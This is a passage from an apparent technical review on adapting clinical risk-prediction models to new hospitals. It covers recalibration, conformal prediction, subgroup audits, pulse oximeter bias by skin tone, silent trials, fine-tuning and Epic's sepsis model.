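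The correction is valid if the model's inputs have the same distribution at both hospitals among patients with the outcome, and also among patients without it. As van Amsterdam's distinction implies, this is more plausible in diagnosis than in prognosis. If the target hospital has fewer deaths only because its patients are younger, and the model already takes age into account, reducing the 30% risk to 11% would understate the patient's danger. Staff can test for this by comparing the unchanged model's average predicted risk with the local death rate. If the two already agree, the correction would make the predictions less accurate.

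In Godau and colleagues' tests on 30 imaging tasks, a correction based on the expected class frequencies kept calibration error close to zero as those frequencies changed. Temperature scaling, a common method that divides all of a model's scores by one number, was not enough because it cannot shift risks up or down. The researchers simulated the change by drawing different proportions of each class from the same images, so the correction's main assumption was true by design. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how the correction would perform at a hospital that also has a different scanner. Only one of 53 earlier publications that used the same datasets mentioned recalibration.

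Past records are the simplest source for the target's outcome frequency. *Inference with generalizable classifier predictions* (2021) describes a way to estimate it without local outcomes. Analysts try a range of possible frequencies, correct the local predicted risks to each one, and choose the frequency that equals the average of the corrected risks. This method relies on the same assumption as the correction. If a new X-ray detector made every image look more abnormal, the estimated frequency would rise even if disease had not become more common.

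### Recalibrating with local outcomes

Staff can use local outcomes to correct the predicted risks without assuming a cause for the errors. Analysts should first measure the unchanged model's performance, as the reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* requires, and then try the smallest adequate change. In the table, *z* is the model's original log-odds.

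| Step | New log-odds | Numbers to estimate | What it corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | a + z | 1 | Risks that are too high or too low on average |
| Intercept and slope | a + b × z | 2 | Also risks that are too extreme or too cautious |
| Refitting | New weights for the inputs | One per weight, plus an intercept | Also inputs whose link with the outcome differs |

In *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026) take the first step by fitting a logistic regression to the target's patients with the coefficient of *z* fixed at 1. For the second, they let the regression estimate that coefficient too. They cite APACHE III-j, a US severity score that overestimated deaths more than twofold in Japanese ICUs and became more accurate after recalibration on Japanese data.

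The number of local outcomes limits how much staff can correct the predicted risks. If a well-calibrated model has an AUROC of 0.88 at a hospital where 10% of patients die, and its scores follow the bell curves described earlier, data on 100 deaths give a margin of error of about ±0.25 for the intercept and ±0.17 for the slope. With 25 deaths, both margins double. An error of 0.25 in the intercept turns a 20% risk into 16% or 24%, which may be tolerable, but an error of 0.5 turns it into 13% or 29%. With 25 deaths, it is therefore safer to correct the intercept alone, and only if the average error is large.

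In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, refitting never outperformed recalibration and often needed substantially more patients to match it, probably because it estimates more parameters. Refitting even the last layer of a multimodal network can mean estimating hundreds of weights.

Recalibration can also provide most of the improvement available from refitting. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* reports on a model that predicts the outcome of pregnancies whose location is not yet known. At new hospitals, its Brier score fell from 0.286 to 0.278 with new intercepts, 0.267 with new intercepts and slopes, and 0.266 after refitting. A closed testing procedure, which uses a series of statistical tests to choose the smallest sufficient update, still selected refitting. A statistically detectable improvement can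 therefore be too small to matter to patients.

Recalibration fails when inputs have different effects at the development and target hospitals. In Elayan and colleagues' simulations, correcting only the intercept worked poorly in this case, and correcting the slope as well gave less stable results. Training a new model with extra weight on development patients who resembled the local ones was more consistent, but the target hospital needs the development data to do this.

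For a multimodal model, a single intercept can also hide opposite errors in patients with and without an X-ray. If both groups have enough outcomes, staff should estimate an intercept for each. They should then check the corrected risks and the alarm threshold on patients whose data they did not use for the correction.

### Calibration and abstention in multimodal models

Adding a modality can improve how well a model ranks patients without making its predicted risks more accurate. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, trained models to identify 25 conditions in Boston ICU patients who had both structured records and chest X-rays. They measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, in percentage points. They also tested abstention,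 in which a model withholds its least certain predictions and refers those patients to a doctor. The last column averages AUROC over a range of abstention rates.

| Model | AUROC | ECE | AUROC with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.681 | 1.42 | 0.625 |
| X-ray only | 0.654 | 9.41 | 0.643 |
| MeTra | 0.707 | 2.32 | 0.661 |
| DrFuse | 0.726 | 2.54 | 0.677 |
| MedFuse | 0.739 | 2.08 | 0.705 |
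| MedFuse, extra weight on rare conditions | 0.742 | 4.88 | 0.764 |

All three fusion designs ranked patients better than either single-modality model, but the records-only model had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). For coronary heart disease, MedFuse's ECE was 3.52, compared with 1.80 for records alone. The average differences in calibration were small and varied between training runs, so the safest conclusion is that fusion did not improve calibration over records alone. Giving rare conditions extra weight more than doubled MedFuse's calibration error, as expected from the class-weighting formula.

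Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the poor results with abstention to severe miscalibration in patients with the rarer conditions. Their calibration measure is doubtful evidence for this because it groups patients by their true diagnosis. If 10% of patients have a condition and a model gives everyone a 10% risk, its predictions are correct on average, but the measure would show an error of 90 percentage points among the patients who have the condition.

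AUROC can also fall after abstention simply because the patients who remain nearly all have low risks and are hard to rank. The study measures uncertainty by entropy, which is highest at a risk of 50%. A well-calibrated model therefore refers a patient with a 40% risk (entropy 0.67) before one with a 2% risk (entropy 0.10). If class weighting multiplied the odds by ten, these patients' predicted risks would be 87% and 17%, with entropies of 0.39 and 0.46, and the model would refer the 2% patient first. A higher AUROC with abstention can therefore be a side effect of inflated risks.

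*Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout, 2026) describes MedCertAIn, a training method designed to improve abstention. The method replaces each fixed weight in MedFuse with a range of plausible values and trains the network to give uncertain predictions for 5,347 deliberately difficult examples. Some 4,485 were corrupted copies of training patients, with noise in the records or blurred and inverted X-rays. The other 862 were patients whose records and X-ray had unusually dissimilar representations.

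On 1,242 test stays, the model predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.835, compared with 0.819 for MedFuse. When AUROC was averaged over abstention rates, the model scored 0.857 and MedFuse 0.659. With corrupted examples alone, the model scored 0.841 on this second measure, so the disagreement between modalities added little. The X-ray helped more, since a version that used only records scored 0.807.

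These results show that MedCertAIn made better decisions about when to abstain on this benchmark, but not that its predicted risks were more accurate. The researchers found that better abstention did not always bring better calibration. The averages also include abstention rates up to 99%, far higher than any ICU could use. A hospital would need results at an abstention rate that matches the share of patients its doctors have time to review. All the patients in both studies came from Boston.

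### Whether uncertainty estimates survive a change of hospital

An uncertainty estimate is most useful if it rises for patients whose outcomes the model predicts poorly. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Deep Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Radiation Pneumonitis Risk Prediction*, tested this with a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy from CT scans and maps of the planned dose. They trained it on patients from a multi-hospital trial and applied it unchanged at Mount Sinai in New York. AUROC was 0.828 there, compared with 0.856 within the trial and 0.891 for a model trained on Mount Sinai's own patients. Uncertainty did not rise noticeably. The researchers see this as a sign of stability, but it could also mean that the estimates were insensitive to the change in population. They did not report the transferred model's calibration at Mount Sinai, which would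 help to distinguish these explanations.

Conformal prediction offers a more formal guarantee. Instead of a risk, it gives each patient a set of possible outcomes: death, survival, both or neither. To aim for 90% coverage, meaning that the set contains the true outcome for 90% of patients, analysts take these steps:

1. For each of *n* calibration patients, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome.
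2. Sort these scores and take the one at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off. With 99 patients, this is the 90th smallest.
3. For a new patient, include every outcome whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

The guarantee holds only if new patients come from the same population as the calibration patients. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that coverage for a set of kidney disease models fell to between 22% and 25% on MIMIC, against a target of 90%. Two of the models still gave a single outcome, which signals certainty, for at least 99% of patients, and most of those predictions were wrong.

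Coverage can hold up in new patient groups. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) tested sepsis models based on gene activity in four patient groups, leaving out each in turn. A logistic regression on groups of related genes averaged 91% coverage, but models that used individual genes fell well short of the 90% target. Calibrating on outcomes from the left-out group brought coverage close to the target for all the models. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) likewise recommends new calibration data for each site.

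A model can have correct overall coverage and still fail for the patients who die. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) predicted death from structured records at 82 eICU hospitals. One model had an overall coverage of 89.5%, but its prediction sets included death for only 16.1% of the patients who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so covering the survivors was almost enough to reach the target. Multiplying all the predicted odds by four and recalculating the cut-off raised coverage of deaths to 59.3%, while leaving AUROC unchanged and barely changing overall coverage. Predicted risks therefore still need to be accurate when a hospital uses conformal prediction.

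Pooling hospitals also hides errors. If coverage is 95% at one hospital and 85% at another of the same size, the pooled figure is exactly 90%. You et al. tried separate cut-offs for patients with and without a certain measurement. In the pooled eICU data, this reduced the largest coverage error by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the model. Within individual hospitals, the improvement was at most 0.5 points, and one model became slightly worse.

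Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, show that a rule can meet its overall coverage guarantee while covering few of the patients who have the outcome. If a share π of patients have the outcome and the permitted error is α, the guarantee ensures coverage of only 1 − α/π among them. In their lung cancer cohort, where 22.8% of patients had the outcome, a permitted error of 10% gives a minimum of 56%. With the same permitted error at a hospital where 10% or fewer have the outcome, the minimum is zero, so the rule could miss all of these patients and still meet its overall target.

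In the same study, the researchers corrected the risks for the local outcome frequency and released patients without review if their prediction set ruled out the event. The correction reduced the number of reviews, but some of the additional patients it released went on to have the event. Using separate cut-offs for patients with and without the event avoided most of these releases, but it sent nearly everyone to review because there were too few events for calibration. For 90% coverage, the cut-off for patients with the event must be based on at least nine such patients, and with only nine it is very rough. A hospital with few local outcomes should use them first to check its predicted risks and alarm threshold, and keep every patient under normal clinical review.

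## Checking that the model works for each patient group

A model whose risks and alarms are right on average can still be wrong for some patients. Suppose its predicted risks are accurate for 90% of a hospital's patients and half what they should be for the other 10%. If both groups have the same death rate, the model's predicted number of deaths is 5% too low, which few hospitals would notice. Staff will find the error only if they check the smaller group separately.

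### Four ways a model can fail a group

A model may work poorly for a group because the training data include too few of its patients. A group that makes up 5% of patients has about 5% of the influence on ordinary training. This matters when health or disease looks different in that group. For example, healthy young adults tend to have higher ECG voltages than healthy older people. A model trained mostly on older patients could mistake those higher voltages for a sign of thickened heart muscle.

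A device may also work less well in one group, as pulse oximeters do in patients with darker skin.

Doctors may order care differently for patient groups that are equally ill. For example, if they order fewer X-rays for patients who don't speak the hospital's main language, a model that has learned to treat a missing X-ray as a sign of health will underestimate those patients' risk. This problem is less likely with vital signs because staff measure them routinely. *Bias in vital signs?* reports that models could barely predict patients' ethnicity from how often staff measured vital signs (AUROC 0.57).

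Finally, staff may record outcomes differently for different patient groups. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients in each of two groups have a disease, but doctors diagnose 90 of them in one group and 60 in the other. A model that matches the records perfectly will predict average risks of 9% and 6%, although the true risk is 10% in both. An audit against the same records would show no error.

| Cause | Typical sign in an audit | First remedy to try |
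|---|---|---|
| Few training patients | Poor ranking within the group | Add patients from the group, if necessary from other hospitals |
| Worse measurement | Errors linked to one device or variable | Replace the device or drop the input |
| Different care | Errors concentrated in patients without a certain test | Leave out observation patterns |
| Different recording of outcomes | Often none | Check outcomes against an independent source |

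### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger and estimates the blood's oxygen saturation from how much of each the tissue absorbs. Experiments on pigs in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* showed that pigment makes the red-light signal less sensitive to changes in saturation. The reading therefore falls too little when saturation drops.

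Sjoding and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020. They took oximeter readings of 92% to 96%, which usually reassure staff, and counted how often a paired blood sample showed a true saturation below 88%. At one hospital, this happened with 11.7% of the readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. In a second, multi-hospital group, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. Most later research supports this finding. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a systematic review, covers 18 retrospective studies, and only one, which was fairly small, found no significant effect of ethnicity.

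Most of those studies used race or ethnicity as a stand-in for skin tone. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured skin tone directly with a spectrophotometer. They tested five fingertip oximeters on 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units and compared 11,018 readings with blood samples. At the same true saturation, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with dark skin than in those with light skin.

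This small difference had a large effect on missed cases. Among patients whose true saturation was 92% or lower, between 1.2% and 26.9% of readings were above 94% for light skin, depending on the device, compared with between 7.6% and 62.2% for dark skin. False alarms were less common in patients with darker skin. The National Health Service supplied these devices for home use, so the figures may not apply to hospital monitors.

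A small bias can have a large effect. Suppose an oximeter's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the average error is zero in patients with light skin and +1.5 points in patients with dark skin.

| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Reads above 94% when the true value is 92% | 16% | 40% |
| Reads 94% or lower when the true value is 96% | 16% | 4% |
| Root mean square error | 2.0 | 2.5 |

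The last row shows √(bias² + SD²), the measure manufacturers usually report. It hardly changes, because random error dominates it. Martin and colleagues found the same in their data. They criticise the international standard for relying on this measure alone and for requiring tests on only ten people, with no rule about skin tone. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, July 2026) reported an error of 1.6% across skin tones for a newly cleared hospital sensor. A device with that error could still read one point too high in dark skin.

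The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed stricter tests in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). The guidance recommends at least 150 participants and 3,000 paired readings, with at least a quarter of participants in each of three skin tone groups. It also recommends a root mean square error below 3% and limits on how much bias may vary with skin tone. Martin and colleagues argue that these limits are too loose because they would allow a difference of 1.5 points, the largest in their study. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

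Any prediction model that uses oximeter readings is affected by their error. If each extra point of saturation lowers the log-odds of death by 0.1, a reading 1.5 points too high turns a 20% risk into about 18%. The harm is greater if developers also use the oximeter to define the outcome, such as a severe lack of oxygen, because patients the device misses are then counted as healthy. A blood sample would show the true value, but doctors have less reason to take one when the oximeter reading is falsely normal.

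A model can use race even when race is not one of its inputs. In *Bias in vital signs?*, models given heart rate, breathing rate and oximeter readings predicted ethnicity with an AUROC of 0.72. When arterial measurements of oxygen saturation replaced the oximeter readings, the AUROC was 0.60.

How much the error harms patients is less certain. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a meta-analysis, concludes that patients with undetected low oxygen have worse outcomes, but that there is insufficient evidence to determine whether these consequences differ by race.

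### How to audit patient groups

1. Choose the groups before seeing any results. Age, sex, and race or ethnicity are the usual minimum. Language, insurance and disability may matter locally, as may skin tone if the model uses an oximeter. With ten independent comparisons at the 95% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant when no real gap exists.
2. Count the patients with the outcome in each group. If sensitivity is about 80%, its margin of error is about ±18 percentage points with 20 such patients, ±8 with 100 and ±4 with 400. Having an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290 patients with the outcome in each group. If a group is too small, the report should say that its result is unknown, because a non-significant gap is not evidence of equal performance.
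3. Report sensitivity, the false positive rate and calibration for each group, all with confidence intervals. Give an interval for each difference between groups as well.
4. Separate patients who have each modality from those who lack it. Otherwise, a gap in who receives an X-ray may look like a fault in the image encoder.
5. Repeat the audit within each hospital before combining the results.

The last step matters because groups are often spread unevenly across hospitals. Suppose a model detects 90% of deaths at hospital A and 60% at hospital B, with no difference between groups at either. If 80% of one group's deaths occur at A and 80% of the other's at B, the pooled sensitivities are 84% and 66%. The model does miss more deaths in the second group, but the remedy is to improve it at hospital B. Adjusting the predictions by group would create a gap between the groups at both hospitals.

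Calibration is needed alongside sensitivity because a model can miss a larger share of cases in one group even when all its risk estimates are correct. The hypothetical model below is perfectly calibrated, ranks patients equally well in both age groups, and raises an alarm at a predicted risk of 20%.

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 5% | 20% |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.86 |
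| Patients with the outcome whom the model misses | 61% | 23% |
| Patients without the outcome who trigger an alarm | 4% | 23% |

Younger patients seldom reach the threshold because the outcome is less common among them. If sensitivity differs between groups but the model is well calibrated in each, the decision to make is therefore where to set the thresholds. If calibration is also poor, this suggests a fault in the model or the data.

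### Whether more data types narrow the gaps

An extra modality could help a patient group if it compensates for a poor measurement, but it could also introduce new errors. In CareBench, Yin and colleagues tested this by comparing racial groups among patients who had both records and X-rays. They measured the gap between each model's best and worst group. Every fusion model had a larger gap in AUPRC than the records-only Transformer when identifying patients' conditions. Several, including DrFuse and InfoReg, also had larger gaps in sensitivity, false positive rate and calibration.

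In nearly all the models, the gap between groups was larger for sensitivity than for the false positive rate. Yin and colleagues conclude that the main problem is missed diagnoses in some groups. Part of this pattern could be chance, because sensitivity is calculated only from the few patients who have a condition. Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 40% and a true false positive rate of 5% in each of four groups, and each group has 50 patients with a condition and 450 without. By chance alone, the measured difference between the highest and lowest groups would average about 14 percentage points for sensitivity and 2 for the false positive rate.

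AUPRC gaps also arise when a condition is more common in one group. But this difference in prevalence affects all the models, so it does not readily explain why the gap grew with fusion. The safest reading is that adding X-rays did not reliably narrow racial gaps at this one Boston hospital.

*Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities* (ICML 2026) found larger gaps by age than by race or sex in all eight tasks it tested. The tasks were diagnosing a clot in the lung and predicting seven later outcomes. The paper tested three pre-trained image encoders on INSPECT, a dataset that pairs CT scans of the lung arteries with health records. The models missed 63% to 80% of cases among patients aged 18 to 40, compared with 31% to 41% among those aged 75 to 90.

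Adding health records hardly changed the predictions, so it could do little to close the gap. It raised AUROC by at most 0.003 for the two stronger encoders, MedImageInsight and MedSigLIP. For the weakest, BiomedCLIP, the gain reached 0.017 in predicting readmission.

The age gap may partly reflect differences in how common the outcomes are at different ages. Many of the outcomes in the CT study are probably rarer in young adults, and in the invented example, miss rates of 61% and 23% arose without any fault in the model. Checking calibration within each age group would help separate this effect from a real failure to recognise disease in younger patients.

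Mamandipoor and colleagues found that their mortality model gave more false alarms for patients over 75. They suggest that the model uses age as a proxy for frailty and so overestimates the risk for older people who are not frail. In MIMIC-IV, the version with notes missed more deaths among Hispanic patients, while the version with notes and X-rays missed fewer among Black patients and women. These results are based on few deaths. The version with X-rays was tested on about 2,000 patients, of whom only about 125 would have died at MIMIC-IV's overall death rate.

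RadFusion, a 2021 benchmark of 1,794 patients, provides more favourable evidence. It combined CT scans with health records to detect clots in the lung, and reported that fusion improved accuracy without creating large differences in sensitivity by sex, age or race. This does not show that fusion narrowed existing gaps, and Yin and colleagues note that RadFusion included only late fusion.

Other researchers build fairness into the fusion method. Zubair, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MultiFair*, argue that modality imbalance and group gaps can reinforce each other, since different groups may depend on different modalities. Their method multiplies each encoder's training steps by:

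B = ρ × (recent change in the other modalities' AUROC) / (recent change in all modalities' AUROC)

Developers choose ρ. The method uses only the size of each change in AUROC, not whether it rose or fell. If AUROC has just changed by 0.04 for the records and 0.01 for the X-ray, the multipliers are 0.2ρ for the records and 0.8ρ for the X-ray, so the X-ray encoder takes relatively larger steps. The method also estimates AUROC for every group and modality during training and adds a penalty for differences between groups.

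Zubair and colleagues report good results on three medical datasets, but their method has a weakness when groups are small. It estimates AUROC from small batches of patients and uses 0.5 when a group's patients in a batch all have the same outcome. If a group makes up 10% of patients and 10% of them have the disease, more than half of batches of 64 will contain no case from that group. A running average smooths these estimates but cannot add the missing information. Equalizing AUROCs would also not remove the differences in missed cases in the age example.

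### Whether fairness carries over to another hospital

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model with small performance gaps between patient groups at one hospital also has small gaps elsewhere. They used six chest X-ray datasets from several countries, along with skin and eye images. Their models used demographic shortcuts, relying partly on signs of age, sex or race to predict disease. Training methods that corrected these shortcuts narrowed the gaps on the original data, but the models with the smallest gaps there were often not the fairest on outside data. The fairest models on outside data tended to be those whose representations contained the least demographic information.

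A model that is fair at one hospital may not be fair at another, possibly in part because hospitals use different pulse oximeters. In Martin and colleagues' study, the difference in the rate of missed cases between people with dark and light skin ranged from 5 to 35 percentage points, depending on the device. A correction that suits one hospital's oximeters could be far too small or too large for another's.

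Models that predict oximeter error may not transfer either. *Development and validation of a bedside-available machine learning model to predict discrepancies* describes a model that uses vital signs, demographics and treatments to identify readings at least 3 points too high. Its AUROC was 0.73 in eICU, where the researchers developed it, and 0.56 in MIMIC-IV, little better than guessing.

More recently, Mamandipoor and colleagues tested for group gaps across databases, although only with structured records. Their model missed more deaths among White patients in MIMIC-IV but showed no notable gaps by race, ethnicity or sex in eICU. Raising White patients' predicted risks to close the gap in MIMIC-IV could therefore have created a new one in eICU. The age-targeted training in the CT study still needs to be tested across databases, because the evidence for it comes from INSPECT alone. There,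 it reduced MedImageInsight's age gap from 0.333 to 0.069 and lowered AUROC by only 0.011, but it was unreliable for BiomedCLIP.

Developers with data from several hospitals can measure the gap between patient groups by internal-external validation and calculate a prediction interval for it, as for AUROC. Suppose the gap in sensitivity averages 2 percentage points over eight hospitals, with a standard deviation of 5 after subtracting chance variation. The prediction interval for a new hospital would run from about −11 to +15 points, so even the direction of the gap there would be uncertain.

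### Separate thresholds and corrections for each group

If a model's predicted risks are too high or too low for a patient group, recalibrating the model for that group helps, provided the local outcome data are trustworthy. This usually means giving the group a separate intercept. A reasonably precise estimate requires about 100 patients in the group who had the outcome, and many small groups will not have that many. If doctors underdiagnose the disease in the group, recalibration will fit the model more closely to the faulty records.

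Separate thresholds can equalise sensitivity even when the predicted risks are already correct, but lowering a group's threshold also raises more false alarms. In the age example, lowering the younger patients' threshold from 20% to 5% would reduce the share of their cases that are missed from 61% to 23%, the same as for older patients. Among 1,000 younger patients, it would find about 19 more cases and raise about 180 more false alarms. That is about nine false alarms for each additional case, whereas a threshold of 20% implies that staff accept at most four.

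Using a different alarm threshold for each age group would treat patients with the same risk differently, since a 10% risk could trigger an alarm for a 30-year-old but not for an 80-year-old. Clinicians may have good reason to accept this if younger patients gain more from treatment. Without such a reason, a single threshold with well-calibrated risks is easier to defend. When outcome rates differ between groups, an imperfect model generally cannot have well-calibrated risks, equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates in all of them, so the hospital must decide which matters most.

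Correcting oximeter readings by race has other problems. Recorded race is a poor measure of skin tone, so the same correction would apply to patients whose oximeters err by different amounts. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) also reports that errors in the eICU data were both higher on average and more widely spread in Black patients, and that subtracting the average leaves the spread unchanged. If the remaining errors have a standard deviation of 2 points in one group and 3 in another, a patient with a true saturation of 88% will still get a reading above 92% in 2.3% of cases in the first group and 9.1% in the second. A different threshold for the second group could equalise the missed cases, but it would cause more false alarms in that group.

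Comparing oximeter readings with each patient's own blood samples avoids racial categories but does not fully remove racial differences in accuracy. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* reports that in US veterans' hospitals, even when a recent blood sample had agreed with the oximeter, later oximeter readings were less reliable in Black patients than in White patients.

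A better sensor would prevent the error. In the pilot study *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a prototype that used lasers instead of light-emitting diodes gave almost the same readings in light and dark skin. Until such devices are available, developers can compare the model with a version that leaves out oximeter readings. If that version narrows the gap and loses little accuracy in any group, it is a simpler remedy than a correction by race.

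## Adapting and monitoring the model after it goes live

A test on past records shows how well a model would have predicted if every result had arrived on time. In live use, an X-ray may reach the software hours late, or a laboratory feed may stop overnight. A hospital should therefore introduce the model in stages. It should first run the model on live data without using the predictions in care, then decide whether to accept, adapt or reject it. If the hospital goes ahead, it should begin with a limited launch and then monitor the model regularly.

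### The silent run

During a silent run, the software stores its predictions for current patients without showing them to staff. Because nobody acts on them, patient outcomes still reflect ordinary care. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a length-of-stay model this way for six months. The run covered 1,052 admissions, and the researchers calculated results every month, which can reveal a decline that one overall figure would hide.

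Hospitals have little guidance on how to run silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that the silent phase has received less attention than development or formal clinical evaluation. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the review found methods and measures varied widely. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* provides a useful checklist that includes data availability, delays, missing values, calibration, results by patient group, and how often patients fall outside the groups the model supports. For a multimodal model, staff should record delays and missing data separately for each modality.

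Delays in test results can matter as much as a model's accuracy. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested a model from Epic, a US supplier of health record software. In the first hour of care, the model's scores are unreliable until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan and 10% at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. At a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases, the model would therefore have flagged about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

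A silent run collects outcomes slowly. An ICU with 600 admissions a year and a 10% death rate needs 20 months to reach 100 deaths. If only 27% of patients have an X-ray, as in CareBench, and their death rate is the same, reaching 100 deaths among those patients takes about six years. A small hospital should therefore use past records to check accuracy and a silent run of a few weeks to check the live data.

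### Choosing whether to accept, recalibrate, fine-tune or reject

Staff should correct data faults first, since a wrong unit can make a model appear to transfer badly. The patient counts below are rough guides, mostly from calculations in earlier sections.

| Finding | Choice | Local data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, risks and alarms are acceptable | Accept unchanged | About 100 patients with the outcome |
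| Ranking is good but risks are wrong | Recalibrate | About 100 with the outcome, or fewer if correcting only the intercept |
| Ranking is poor although the inputs are correct | Fine-tune | Probably several hundred with the outcome, including many with each modality, plus separate test patients |
| The model does no better than records alone | Reject it or use the records-only version | About 400 with the outcome to detect an AUROC gain of 0.02 |

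Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) write in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that a hospital can change the alarm threshold, choose a different target population or postpone the launch.

Fine-tuning continues the model's training on local patients, and it can easily overfit. Suppose one linear layer combines 256 numbers from the records with 512 from the X-ray. Including the constant, the layer has 769 adjustable values, so it can generally fit the outcomes of up to 769 patients perfectly, even if those outcomes are shuffled at random. A low error on the patients used for fine-tuning is therefore no evidence that the model has improved.

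Fine-tuning on few patients can also upset the balance between modalities. If 40 of 400 local patients died and 27% had an X-ray, the image encoder has only about 11 deaths with X-rays to learn from. A large encoder can memorise those images, and the fine-tuned model may then give X-rays more weight even though its predictions from images have become worse for new patients. Modality imbalance can also make the model stop using the images.

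To detect either problem, developers should test each modality's predictions separately on held-out patients, before and after fine-tuning. They should also compare the weight each modality receives. Freezing the encoders is safer when there is little data. In a late-fusion model with two modalities, developers can then adjust only three values (a constant and one weight per modality) instead of 769. Tranchellini and colleagues found that retraining an outside model worked best when there were fewer than about 8,000 local stays, but a few hundred may not be enough.

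Once the hospital has chosen a version, it should introduce the alarms in one or two units with enough staff to respond. Poursoltan and colleagues suggest recording how clinicians respond, how long they take to act, their workload and the patients' outcomes. If units start at different times, preferably in random order, the hospital can compare units with and without alarms during the same months.

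### What the aortic dissection example shows about fine-tuning

An aortic dissection is a tear in the inner wall of the body's main artery. Eggleton, Ryan and Gallego (2026) report in *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection* that one model's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.67 at another hospital and rose to 0.74 after fine-tuning on local data.

The figures come from *Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs to Triage Patients* (Kolossváry, Raghu and colleagues, 2023), whose model had a broader purpose. It predicted whether, within 30 days, a patient with chest pain would have a blocked or narrowed heart artery, a clot in the lung or an aortic dissection, or would die from any cause. The model used late fusion to combine a chest X-ray, age, sex and the result of a troponin or D-dimer blood test. It did not use ECGs or notes.

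The developers trained the image network on 23,005 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital and tested the model on 22,764 at Brigham and Women's Hospital, also in Boston. They aimed to spare low-risk patients further tests while detecting 99% of those with the outcome. The last two percentages below follow from the sensitivity, specificity and PPV in Eggleton and colleagues' review.

| Test | AUROC | Patients who could avoid further tests |
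|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts General | 0.86 | 14.1% |
| Brigham, unchanged model | 0.67 | About 5.6% |
| Brigham, after fine-tuning | 0.74 | About 8.4% |

Fine-tuning recovered just over a third of the lost AUROC and about a third of the lost benefit to patients. Sensitivity was 99.0% in all three rows, which suggests the researchers reset the threshold each time using local outcomes. A hospital that kept the original threshold could have missed more patients.

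None of these three AUROCs measures how well the model detects dissection. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Can Deep Learning Assessment of X-Rays Improve Triage of Patients*, the fine-tuned model's AUROC for dissection at the second hospital was 0.83, compared with 0.66 for age, sex and blood tests. The combined outcome was far more common than dissection. Judging by the published PPV, about 19% of the patients at Massachusetts General had the combined outcome, whereas Eggleton and colleagues reported dissection in 1 in 980 emergency visits for chest pain that did not follow an injury.

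The unchanged model had an AUROC of 0.67 at the Brigham, lower than the 0.76 that a model using only age, sex and blood tests had achieved at Massachusetts General. A hospital should therefore check whether the simpler model does better on its own patients before fine-tuning an image model.

### Epic's sepsis model, from 2021 to 2026

Epic's sepsis model is the best-documented example of a prediction model that spread to hundreds of hospitals before thorough outside testing, although it uses variables from the health record rather than raw images or waveforms. Epic released the first version in 2018. A 2021 test at a large academic hospital found an AUROC of 0.63, as *From Algorithm to Bedside* recounts. The model missed two thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations.

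Later tests gave similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* calculated a pooled AUROC of 0.65, while Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83. One suspected cause is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so such a model's alerts can reflect that suspicion instead of providing a warning.

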